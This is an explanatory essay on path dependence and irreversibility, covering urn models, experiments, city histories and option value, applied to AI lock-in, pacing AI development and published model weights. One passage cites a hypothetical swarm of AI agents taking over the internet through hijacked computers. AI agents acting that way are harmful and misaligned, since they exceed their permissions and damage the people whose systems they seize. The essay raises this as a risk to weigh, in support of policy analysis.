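**The rules change.** Suppose the chance of losing power starts at 10% and halves every period. Either party can still lose power in any period, but losses soon become so rare that the early ones largely decide the result. Even in the long run, the party that started in power has about an 83% chance of holding it. The rules change in the same way whoever governs, so this advantage doesn't depend on anyone rigging them. In other cases, the outcome itself changes the rules. Page mentions voters whose chance of switching between conservative, liberal and independent depends on what other voters believe, so each switch affects the next. He also suggests this is one way to understand historical "lever points".

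**There are too many states.** The Pólya urn gains a ball with every draw and never returns to an earlier mixture, so no finite list of states can describe it. A process with a finite but enormous number of states can also take so long to settle that Page considers its equilibrium a meaningless prediction. Rare transitions can make a process just as slow to settle, even with only two states. If the party in power has a 0.1% chance of losing it each year, the theorem applies, but the party that started in power still has a 91% chance of holding it after a century and a 57% chance after a thousand years. The starting point eventually stops mattering, but it still matters over a 100-year horizon.

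**Some states are out of reach.** In Page's *Cascade*, an urn holds one maroon and one brown ball. Someone draws and replaces balls until the same colour has come up three times in a row, then removes the other colour for good. If the first ball is maroon, maroon has a 57% chance of winning. After two maroon balls in a row the chance is 71%, and after three it is 100%. People who copy the choices of those before them can produce a similar pattern, for example when they buy a share because others have bought it. This kind of failure is harder to prove than it looks, because the analyst must show that no route back exists, however unlikely. (Whether someone outside the process could put the missing ball back is a question about irreversibility.)

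### Path dependence without increasing returns

Increasing returns are one way to break the theorem's conditions, but history can have a lasting effect without them. Page's *Balancing Pólya* urn starts with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. The person who draws a ball returns it and adds one of the paired colour: maroon for red, red for maroon, brown for green, green for brown. Drawing a colour makes it less likely on the next draw. After a first draw of red, the chance of red falls from 1/4 to 1/5.

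If you paint the red balls maroon and the green balls brown, though, you get an ordinary Pólya urn. The two pairs can therefore settle at any split, such as 80% red and maroon to 20% green and brown. Red could stand for motorways, maroon for suburbs, green for railways and brown for flats near stations. A new motorway makes the next project more likely to be a suburb than another motorway, and the suburb then needs a road. A planner who looked only at motorways would find decreasing returns, even though the city as a whole was growing around the car.

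Page's *Locked-out Process* starts with ten maroon and ten brown balls. In each of the first 19 periods someone draws a ball and throws it away, and from then on the one remaining ball is drawn every time. Drawing a maroon ball in the first period lowers the chance of drawing maroon in the second from 50% to 47%, so there are no increasing returns, but the history of draws still determines which colour is left.

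The most important draws in this urn come late. Throwing away a maroon ball first, instead of a brown one, lowers maroon's chance of surviving only from 53% to 47%. If one ball of each colour is left, the next draw decides which colour survives. Path dependence therefore doesn't imply that the earliest events matter most. If the AI transition resembles a process of elimination, the contest between the last two contenders could matter far more than who led at the beginning.

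Page thinks that exclusion also explains the QWERTY keyboard better than increasing returns do. He imagines a salesperson who visits five people at random and offers either a QWERTY typewriter or a rival design for $5. The first person values each machine at $2, the second at $4, and so on up to $10. Suppose each sale makes that design worth $2 more to everyone and doesn't change the value of the other. The three people who value a design at more than $5 buy it, and their purchases raise its value above $5 for the other two, who then buy it as well. Everyone ends up owning both machines, whatever order the sales came in.

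Now suppose that each sale leaves the value of its own design unchanged but lowers the value of the other by $2. If the two keenest people both buy QWERTY, the third does too, and nobody then wants the rival. If one of them buys QWERTY and the other buys the rival, the third person buys neither, and the market ends up with two rival machines and one QWERTY. The order of sales decides the result, although neither design has increasing returns.

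The conclusion depends on people being willing to own two typewriters. As Page notes, if each person can buy only one, path dependence returns even when the only effect of a sale is to make its own design more attractive. He counts the limit of one purchase as a form of exclusion, though an economist who preferred the older account could call that a matter of labelling. It is still useful to look for what each choice takes away from the alternatives. Budgets, land, time and political power are limited, so using them for one project leaves less for others. We have more reason to expect a lasting effect when an AI company buys up scarce chips or persuades a government to ban its competitors than when it merely improves quickly.

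### Does the order matter?

The order of events makes no difference in the Pólya urn, which is often used as the standard model of path dependence. Suppose the first four draws are three maroon balls and then a brown one. The probability of this sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If the brown ball comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Both sequences leave four maroon balls and two brown ones, so the probabilities of later draws are also the same. Page calls this *phat dependence*, using an anagram of "path" for processes in which the set of past events matters but their order doesn't.

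This is compatible with the lasting effect of the first ball. If the first ball is maroon instead of brown, more maroon balls are likely to follow, so the set of events changes. Once we know the whole set, it doesn't matter which ball came first.

In another of Page's urns, the first draw adds one ball of the chosen colour, the second adds two, the third four, and so on. Maroon followed by brown gives a 40% chance of maroon on the next draw, while brown followed by maroon gives 60%. A statistical model that only counts past events would not distinguish these two histories. Arguments about AI policy often concern the order of events. An international agreement made before one country has a decisive lead might constrain that country, while the same agreement made afterwards might only record its victory. Evidence that the agreement and the lead both affect the outcome would not show whether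 their order does.

### Songs in parallel worlds

Historians have only one history to study, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", in which every song started with no downloads and people could see only the downloads from their own world.

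The worlds began with the same songs and conditions, and random assignment made their groups of people alike, so lasting differences had to come from chance and from people's responses to earlier choices. To measure how much difference chance would produce without social influence, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the people who had chosen independently into two random halves and compared the results. A song's market share differed more between the worlds than between these halves.

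The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, they arranged the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each participant. In the second, they listed the songs by popularity, which made earlier participants' choices harder to ignore. The differences between worlds were larger in the second run, and so was the gap between hits and failures within each world.

Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who chose independently, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. History strongly affected which of the reasonably good songs became hits, but had much less effect on whether a terrible song could become one.

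Later experiments support the finding. Salganik and Watts (2009) obtained similar results from participants with quite different backgrounds and preferences. *Leading the Herd Astray* changed the early history by inverting the true popularity of the songs shown to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

These experiments are the most direct evidence here, because the researchers could rerun the process. The experiments cannot show how long the effect would last in a real music market, where people hear songs repeatedly and companies advertise them. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, but a real market gives a good song that was overlooked many more years to find an audience.

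### Bombed cities and river towns

Since a country's history can't be rerun, one test is to study a large shock that hit some places and spared others. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. Allied bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted, while about 80% of the cities in the sample were almost untouched. If city sizes depended heavily on accidents of history, bombing this severe should have permanently changed the sizes of the bombed cities.

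Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth after the war with its growth from 1940 to 1947, using deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the effect of the bombing. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the damage to a city's relative size was permanent, and −1 that the city had recovered completely. By 1960 the coefficient was −1.048. When they allowed for growth before the war, it was −0.759 by 1960 and −1.027 by 1965, so cities had regained about three-quarters of the lost growth by the first date and all of it by the second. Government aid explains little of the recovery. The populations of the four worst-hit cities grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and aid accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

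One objection is that the cities recovered because residents who had fled went home. Deaths averaged only about 1% of the population in cities with casualties, so most of the decline was due to refugees. Davis and Weinstein reply that returning refugees cannot explain the recovery of Hiroshima, where an atomic bomb immediately killed about 21% of residents, or of Nagasaki, where another killed 8.5%. Both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer. Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery mainly to permanent advantages of location, such as access to the sea or a large plain.

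A return to the old pattern does not prove that only one pattern was possible. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, but there may be another bowl beside it where it could have settled instead. The bombing came long after people had founded these cities, so it tested whether the existing pattern could recover from a shock. Different early settlers might have produced a different pattern that was just as robust.

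Evidence from inside Hiroshima gives some support to this alternative. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data on individual city blocks, finds that the destroyed centre became the main hub again within five years. The natural and other fixed advantages observed in the study do not explain why. Perhaps people and businesses returned because they expected others to do so, in which case the recovery depended on the city's past.

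In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) tested for a second stable equilibrium in eight manufacturing industries across 114 cities and found no support for one. Cities typically recovered both their population and their share of manufacturing. This counts against the idea that a shock can easily push a city into a new pattern, although a stronger shock than this bombing might still do so.

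Long persistence doesn't establish that an outcome depends on history either. Davis and Weinstein also found a correlation of 0.76 between the population densities of Japanese regions in 1600 and in 1998. Good harbours would produce such a correlation, and so would a head start that each generation passed on to the next. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to study a place whose original advantage has disappeared.

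Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found many such places in the United States. A portage is a stretch where people had to carry boats or cargo overland, for example around rapids. Traders had to stop there, and towns grew up to serve them. Richmond, Virginia, began at the falls of the James River, where boats carrying tobacco from inland met ocean-going ships. Canals and railways later made these stops unnecessary. Counties where a river crossed the "fall line", usually the site of its last rapids before the sea, had on average 13.1% of the water-transport jobs along that river in 1880 and 2.6% in 1930.

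Almost every place where a river in the south-eastern United States crosses the fall line still has an urban area of some size, and Bleakley and Lin found no evidence that these places were in decline. Places elsewhere on the same river make a good comparison because they have the river but never had the rapids. The size of a town also reflects the trade it once served. In Georgia, the Savannah River drains a large area above its falls, while the Ogeechee drains a small one. Augusta, on the Savannah, is now about ten times the size of Louisville, on the Ogeechee.

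Old buildings do not seem to explain why people stayed at portage sites, because a smaller share of the housing there dates from the portage era than in the rest of the sample. Transport links and social ties did not explain the pattern either. Bleakley and Lin cannot rule out some other durable asset, but they think it more likely that people want to live near other people, and that the old towns determined where they gathered.

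This is good evidence that an obsolete cause can have a lasting effect, though the cause was hardly an accident. Settlers with the same boats and rivers would probably have built a town at the falls of the James again, but if railways had come first, the settlers might have built it somewhere else. Richmond's location therefore depends on the order in which settlement and technology arrived, but perhaps not on any particular trader's decisions.

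The American and Japanese results need not conflict. Bleakley and Lin point out that natural conditions vary more within Japan than within the American regions they studied, which are relatively flat. Where one site is much better than the others, most histories will lead to it, but early events have more influence when many sites are about equally good. Quality similarly limited the influence of early events on the songs, since the worst ones rarely became hits in any world.

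### Would petrol cars always have won?

Page guesses that petrol cars would win almost every rerun of history because they had such an advantage. Petrol was easier than electricity to supply to a mostly rural population. He reports no data that test this guess.

How plausible Page's argument is depends on what changes between the reruns. It is most convincing if the only change is that a few thousand more people buy electric cars around 1900, while the power network grows as it did in reality. Farmers would still have had nowhere to charge an electric car, so petrol would probably have won the national market.

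The answer could be different if the power network had reached the countryside 20 years earlier. That would have removed much of the advantage Page relies on, although petrol might still have won for other reasons, such as range. His argument treats the late arrival of rural electricity as fixed, but governments and companies might have built the network sooner. So even if sales of electric cars in 1900 made no difference, the choice between petrol and electricity could still have been path dependent with respect to infrastructure.

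The answer also depends on which feature of the outcome is being explained. The large rural population helps to explain why petrol vehicles came to dominate nationally, but it explains less well what taxis and delivery vans used inside cities that already had electricity. These could have been separate markets with different outcomes.

A researcher could test the claim by comparing places that received electricity at different times for reasons unrelated to cars. If electric cars lasted no longer in the places that had power early, Page's view would gain support. If they did much better there, the late arrival of the network would seem to have decided the outcome, at least for several decades. It might not have decided the very long-run outcome, since electric cars could eventually replace petrol ones in either history.

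### Five pictures of the long-term future

The same test applies to the AI transition, although no one can run it on real civilisations. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) uses a similar thought experiment. It measures an institution's stability by the forecast of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Whether this observer would say that an early event matters depends on which of five pictures of the future is right.

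| Picture | What happens | Would different early events change the long-run result? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Humanity almost certainly goes extinct within a million years | No, extinction comes either way |
| B | Darwinian pressure makes intelligent life spread through space and evolve towards maximum reproduction | No, competition leads to the same result |
| C | Moral reflection leads intelligent life to one "higher" goal, such as making all creatures happy | No, reflection leads to the same goal |
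| D | It is never possible to predict what intelligent beings will choose in the next thousand years | Perhaps, but nobody could predict how |
| E | Many features of society can become stable for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms | Yes, early events help to select the form |

Picture D is the hardest to classify. A small event today could change every later century without favouring any kind of result, much as swapping two names in a rotation changes the order for ever. The outcome would then depend on history, but nobody could use that dependence to steer it.

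Forethought argues for E, mainly as a claim about what AGI would make possible. It considers D unlikely but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for A, B or C as the probable end point. So someone can accept that very stable institutions are feasible and still expect every history to lead to the same outcome.

In MacAskill's example of a race between the United States and China, we can test whether the outcome depends on history by changing the winner while keeping the technology the same. If B is right, competition will eventually push either country's values towards whatever reproduces fastest. If C is right, the citizens of either country will reason their way to the same goal. The winner's identity has a lasting effect on values only if neither process is strong enough to prevent it and the two countries would have used their power differently.

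**The case for selection.** The argument for B holds even if nobody wants the result. Suppose groups with one set of values own 99% of the world's resources, and groups with another own 1%. If the majority's resources grow by 1% a year and the minority's by 1.1%, the minority catches up after about 4,600 years. That is a long time in politics but very short compared with the millions of years that intelligent life could last. If those growth rates persist, even a head start this large is temporary.

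History provides some support. As Forethought notes, farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and this probably made people more willing to accept it. Isolation let Japan keep an unusual policy of almost completely giving up guns, but competition led it to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

The calculation works only if the difference in growth persists. The majority might copy whatever makes the minority grow faster while keeping its own values. Forethought thinks that AGI could make such copying much easier, because AI systems might pursue power and wealth equally well whatever their final goals. If both groups then grew at the same rate, the ratio of 99 to 1 would last indefinitely. A sufficiently dominant group could also stop the others from growing. So selection produces the same outcome whatever the history only if competition continues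 and some values keep an advantage.

People with very different starting points might come to agree if they had enough time, information and freedom to reflect. This is more likely if there are moral facts to discover. Forethought suggests that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving in very similar ways, and that perhaps hardly anyone would choose to build an institution that could never change its goals. If so, a bad start would do less damage, because later generations could correct it.

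This argument also has a weak link, because it requires every history to lead to a society that reflects and acts on what it learns. A ruler who feared losing control might ban the kinds of reasoning that could change people's minds. In terms of the ergodic theorem, some states would then be out of reach. Even if all free societies would converge, whether a society becomes free to reflect at all could still depend on early events. Agreement among philosophers today would not settle this, because the argument also depends on who holds power and what they permit.

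**The case for contingency.** Conquest, revolution, new technology and the deaths of rulers have so far kept societies changing. The case for E is that advanced AI could end these sources of change while many different values could still prevail. In the earlier two-party example, history had a lasting effect when the chance of losing power fell quickly enough, even though neither party had an advantage. If AI reduced the chance of political change in a similar way, the world could keep whatever arrangement happened to exist at the time, even if it was no better or more competitive than the alternatives.

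Forethought also argues that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose there are two such states, and society has a 0.1% chance of entering each one every year. After a thousand years, there is an 86% chance that it has settled in one of them, and which one will have been a matter of luck. This is a good reason to doubt that everything will stay in flux, as in D.

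The argument is a weaker reason to prefer E to the first three pictures. If the yearly chances were 0.198% for one state and 0.002% for the other, society would settle just as quickly, but 99% of histories would end in the same state. The argument shows that some features will probably become stable. Showing that early events decide which ones requires evidence that several stable states are reachable and that those events meaningfully change the odds of reaching each one.

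## How to test whether a change can be undone

A society may stay in one arrangement for centuries if nobody interferes with it, so an analyst also needs to test whether anyone could reverse the change. One test compares the cost of reversing it with what people would pay to do so. For each actor able to intervene, let C be the lowest cost at which they could restore the earlier condition within the horizon, and let W be the most they would pay to do so at any point within it. The change is irreversible over that horizon if C is greater than W for every actor.

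The test applies to groups as well as individuals. Suppose that undoing a change costs 20 and that ten companies would each pay up to 3. None of them will act alone, but together they would pay up to 30, so they can reverse the change if organising themselves costs less than 10. The result can also change over time, for example if new technology lowers C or a ruler changes their mind and W rises.

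### What counts as restoring it

Suppose a landowner fells a wood of 300-year-old oaks. The loss has three grades, depending on what people want back.

- *Physically impossible to restore.* Nobody can bring back those particular trees, whatever they spend.
- *Possible, but prohibitively costly.* If the owner has since built houses on the land, someone could buy them all, demolish them and replant. Hardly anyone would.
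- *Restorable in function, though not in detail.* If people valued the wood because it held back floodwater, faster-growing trees might do the same job within a few decades.

Whether a change can be undone also depends on how much time is allowed and who would undo it. Cleared land cannot become a wood of 300-year-old oaks within a century, but it could within four. Neighbours who miss the wood cannot replant land they don't own, but a government might buy it. Many arguments rest on the assumption that if the exact original cannot be restored, its function cannot be either. The people who died in Hiroshima could not be brought back, but the city returned to its earlier growth trend after the war, so its place among Japanese cities was recoverable.

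Most standard examples in economics are changes that people could reverse at a high cost. Puffert explains that gradual change is impractical when the parts of a system have to fit together and everyone gains from a common standard, while rapid change requires many parties to coordinate. C therefore includes the cost of reaching agreement as well as the cost of the work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis used this point against the early literature on path dependence. They argued that if a better standard is worth more than it costs to reach, someone will find a way to profit from arranging the move, and that otherwise the existing standard is the most efficient one available once all the costs are counted. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee how well each alternative will turn out. People may keep a standard because changing it costs too much or because they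 haven't discovered that they would gain from changing it, so persistence alone is poor evidence of irreversibility.

### Is long-run path dependence a form of irreversibility?

According to the ergodic theorem, one way the past can keep its influence for ever is if some states can't be reached from others. A process that can never get from one state to another sounds irreversible by definition, so the test for permanent influence and the test for irreversibility may be the same.

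In *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, Castaldi and Dosi describe the claim that history matters as "intimately related" to the irreversibility of time, and remark that a cow will yield a lot of steaks but no quantity of steaks will yield a cow. Similarly, they say that people who have learnt something would not return to yesterday's beliefs and actions, even if yesterday's circumstances came back.

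Testing for path dependence means checking what a system does if left alone, while testing for irreversibility means checking what intervention can achieve. A light switch is path dependent but reversible. If nobody touches it, a light that is on stays on and a light that is off stays off, so the starting position completely determines the long run. Yet anyone in the room can flip the switch with almost no effort.

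The objector could reply that a proper model would include the people in the room. Each state could then lead to the other, and the initial position need not matter forever. That is correct, and it connects the two concepts, because a change is physically irreversible when there is no route back in a model that includes everything anyone could do. But most models of path dependence leave those actions out. Page's urns, for example, include no one who could tip out the balls and start again, so we can't infer what such a person could do from a proof that history has a lasting effect on the urn.

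Slaughtering a cow is a better example of irreversibility than of path dependence. Nobody can undo the slaughter, but the cow will be dead in fifty years whether or not the farmer slaughters it today.

Some systems start to change at one threshold and change back only at another, which is called *hysteresis*. Suppose a company can use a new machine that costs 7 a year more to run than its old one. Installing the machine costs the equivalent of 3 a year, and removing it would cost the same. The company adopts the machine when a subsidy rises above 10 a year, which covers both the extra running cost and the installation. It then keeps the machine until the subsidy falls below 4, when the annual loss exceeds the cost of removal.

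| History of the subsidy | Does the company use the machine at the end? |
|---|---|
| 0, then 7 | No |
| 0, then 11, then 7 | Yes |
| 0, then 11, then 7, then 3, then 7 | No |

At a subsidy of 7, whether the company uses the machine depends on history. If a government raised the subsidy from 7 to 11 and then returned it to 7, the company would keep using the machine. A cut to 3 would reverse this, so the government would be wrong to conclude that the change was permanent. Thirty years of data with the subsidy at 7 would not show this, because nobody would have tried a lower subsidy. The analyst has to look for the subsidy at which adoption stops, which may be far from the one at which it started.

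The same company can also pass or fail the test for long-run path dependence, depending on how the subsidy moves, even if the government's options are the same. If the subsidy always stays between 4 and 10, the company's initial state lasts forever. If the subsidy wanders at random and keeps crossing both thresholds, the initial state eventually stops mattering.

**The same end from every start.** Conversely, a change can be impossible to undo even though every history leads to it. Suppose an archive holds the only copy of a film and never copies it. The film has a 10% chance of burning each year in a warehouse and a 2% chance in a vault. Its chance of surviving 20 years is 12% in the warehouse and 67% in the vault. Its chance of surviving 300 years is practically zero in the warehouse and 0.2% in the vault. The loss is irreversible whenever it happens, but the choice of storage greatly affects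 whether the film survives 20 years and hardly affects whether it survives 300.

### Two standards that people changed

For two decades after the American Civil War, most railways in the South used a gauge of 5 feet, while most lines further north used Stephenson's gauge or something very close to it. Where the two networks met, workers had to move the freight to another train or change the wheels on the cars. Over two days from 31 May 1886, tens of thousands of workers moved one rail three inches inward on more than 11,000 miles of southern track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was near enough to Stephenson's for trains to use both.

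The work was quick because the companies had prepared for months. They agreed on a date, adapted locomotives and wagons, drove many of the new spikes in advance and stopped traffic during the change. A company that converted alone would have gained a connection to the north but lost one to its southern neighbours. By converting together, the companies kept their southern connections, and every company could expect to benefit from through traffic.

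Sweden's switch to driving on the right met more resistance. Swedes drove on the left, although their neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and it took effect on 3 September 1967. It cost a little over 600 million kronor. Workers changed about 360,000 road signs, towns altered junctions and bus stops, and operators needed buses with doors on the other side.

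No single driver could have done this safely, and most voters did not want to pay for it. The state was willing to pay and could make everyone move at the same moment. Delay would have raised the cost, because the number of cars was growing.

Neither case restored an earlier condition, since people moved from one stable standard to another. But the hardest part was getting everyone to move together, and going back would require the same coordination. Both cases were also easier than many changes, because once the authorities had set a date, almost nobody gained by refusing to switch.

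### What it is worth to keep a choice open

A decision-maker who doesn't know whether a change is irreversible can still ask how much the possibility should matter. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an answer in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. An irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on later information, and an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out this loss. The gain from keeping the choice open is called *option value*, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

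Suppose a government has to decide whether to deploy a new AI system. With probability 0.6 the system is good, and deployment yields 10 in the first period and 90 afterwards. With probability 0.4 it is bad, and deployment yields −12 and then −108. The government will learn which it is after the first period, whether or not it deploys.

| Choice | If good | If bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
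| Deploy now, with no way back | 100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait, then deploy only if good | 90 | 0 | 54 |
| Deploy now, with free reversal | 100 | −12 | 55.2 |

Deploying irreversibly has a positive expected value, so a government that compared it only with never deploying would go ahead. But waiting has a far higher expected value, because it gives up the first-period gain of 10 if the system is good but avoids the whole loss if it is bad.

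This advantage comes almost entirely from learning. If the government expected to learn nothing during the first period, deploying later would be worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 108 = 10.8, slightly less than deploying now.

If reversal costs R, deploying now and reversing if necessary is worth 55.2 − 0.4R. At R = 3 this equals the value of waiting, and above 3 it is better to wait. A government that had deployed a bad system would still pay 4, or even 100, to avoid a further loss of 108. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when a change is reversible. Here it is enough to show that undoing the change would cost more than 3, which is much easier than showing that it can't be undone.

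The example assumes that people learn about a technology without using it, but in practice they may have to use it to find out what it does. If they learn nothing by waiting, they might try it on a small scale. If they irreversibly deploy a tenth of the system now, and the rest only if it proves good, the expected value is 0.6 × 91 − 0.4 × 12 = 49.8, compared with 12 for full deployment now. This works only if a small trial reveals the same dangers as full use and does no more than a tenth of the damage.

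Companies face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice by comparing immediate deployment, a pilot and waiting. A firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own organisation, whereas a firm that runs a pilot learns something at a limited cost. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision still to make.

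### How slowly should AI spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector that has already adopted it has some chance of being unable to switch back. (As a possible example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.)

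In their main case, where the damage in a disaster exceeds the new technology's output, society should adopt it in a sector only if

current gain > μ × λ × η × loss.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the total value that a trapped sector would lose from then on. With the illustrative starting values, μλη is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent a year.

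Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in the model. If every sector could always switch back, η and the right-hand side would both be zero. Society should then adopt the technology wherever it was more productive, however harmful it might prove, because it could stop as soon as the disaster struck.

As time passes without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and spread as confidence grows. In the numerical example, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

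A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large compared with its output. This is because the damage grows with the technology's capability, and because faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If the potential damage is relatively small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

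The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. They also assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. If early use taught people how to use it safely, a few sectors should start sooner. Another limitation is that a disaster in the model, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average, whereas people who expect an intelligence explosion worry about much shorter periods.

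In this model, companies acting on their own would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes could correct this if the government knew enough to set a different tax for each sector. Without that knowledge, the government could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

### Would an extra year or two help?

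In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

The argument holds even if some of the possible harms are reversible. In Amodei's nearest example, a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People might be able to repair that damage, but as in the deployment example, waiting can still be the better choice if reversal is expensive enough.

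Amodei is most persuasive on what people would learn during a pause. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to solve later alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that people can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In the example's terms, waiting in 2023 would have been worth close to 10.8, and waiting now is worth closer to 54. Someone could object that the extra time would also have gone into laws and institutions, which did not depend on studying the models.

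Extra time can also make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a developer that can scale a technology up but not down, and that learns both by scaling it and as time passes. They recommend that a regulator cap how much the developer can scale up in each period and revise the cap as information arrives. The regulator doesn't need to know everything the developer knows. A developer that goes slower than the cap does so to keep its own options open, and they prove that this never leaves society worse off in their model. In an extension of the model, safety research or new institutions can make a dangerous technology safe, though this may become harder as the technology's scale increases.

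That model has only one developer, however. If a rival deploys first, waiting may not keep the choice open. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a rival's irreversible deployment would be worth −30 to the government and has probability s of happening during the wait. Waiting is then worth 54 − 84s, which is less than the 12 from immediate deployment if s is above 50%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports limits on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models.

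Someone must also be able to act on what they learn. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep regulatory options open. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that they could check whether companies keep their commitments. If the evaluators found a serious problem but no one had the authority or the will to stop the company, the extra time would help much less.

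Waiting also causes irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay. The analysis should count their deaths alongside the risks of going too fast.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI development, but rejects stopping or pausing it. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day waiting period itself.

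Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of wide distributions, and the group favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does. The estimates are still far short of a year, so the waiting periods alone would probably not provide the time Amodei says is needed.

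The critics also disagree with him about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is too short for that, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants developers to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

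The main uncertainty is what one year of work would achieve. A year could remove much of the danger if most of it comes from faults that careful testing would reveal within months, but it may achieve very little if safety depends on a discovery that is ten years away. Amodei gives good reasons to think that time is worth more now than in 2023, but he does not show that one or two years would be enough.

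### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. People often call publishing weights irreversible, which is right about one feature of the world but much less certain about others.

A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the file from its website in minutes, but it cannot make sure that nobody else has a copy. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the weights and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting them when asked. The probability that no copy survives is about 1 in 23,000. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people continued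 to share them.

The harm from a model may be easier to reverse than the spread of its copies. If a model is dangerous because it finds flaws in software, defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws. Software might become as secure as before without anyone recovering the copies. Restoring safety would probably be harder if the model helped people to make biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take longer to develop and distribute than software repairs.

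Publication can also be irreversible without having a lasting effect. If another company would have published an equally capable model six months later, the first publication mainly changes what people can do during those six months. The effect would last longer if no one else was about to publish, or if the first publication led other companies to publish.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) recommends that regulators first choose between releasing an algorithm immediately and testing it in a restricted setting, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Model weights have to be tested before publication, because withdrawing them afterwards will not work. A developer that keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet can still switch it off, although some users may already have trained other models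 on its answers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Some changes have no single step to reverse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society through many small, individually reasonable uses of AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions may have less reason to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could eventually become irreversible even if no AI system tried to seize power.

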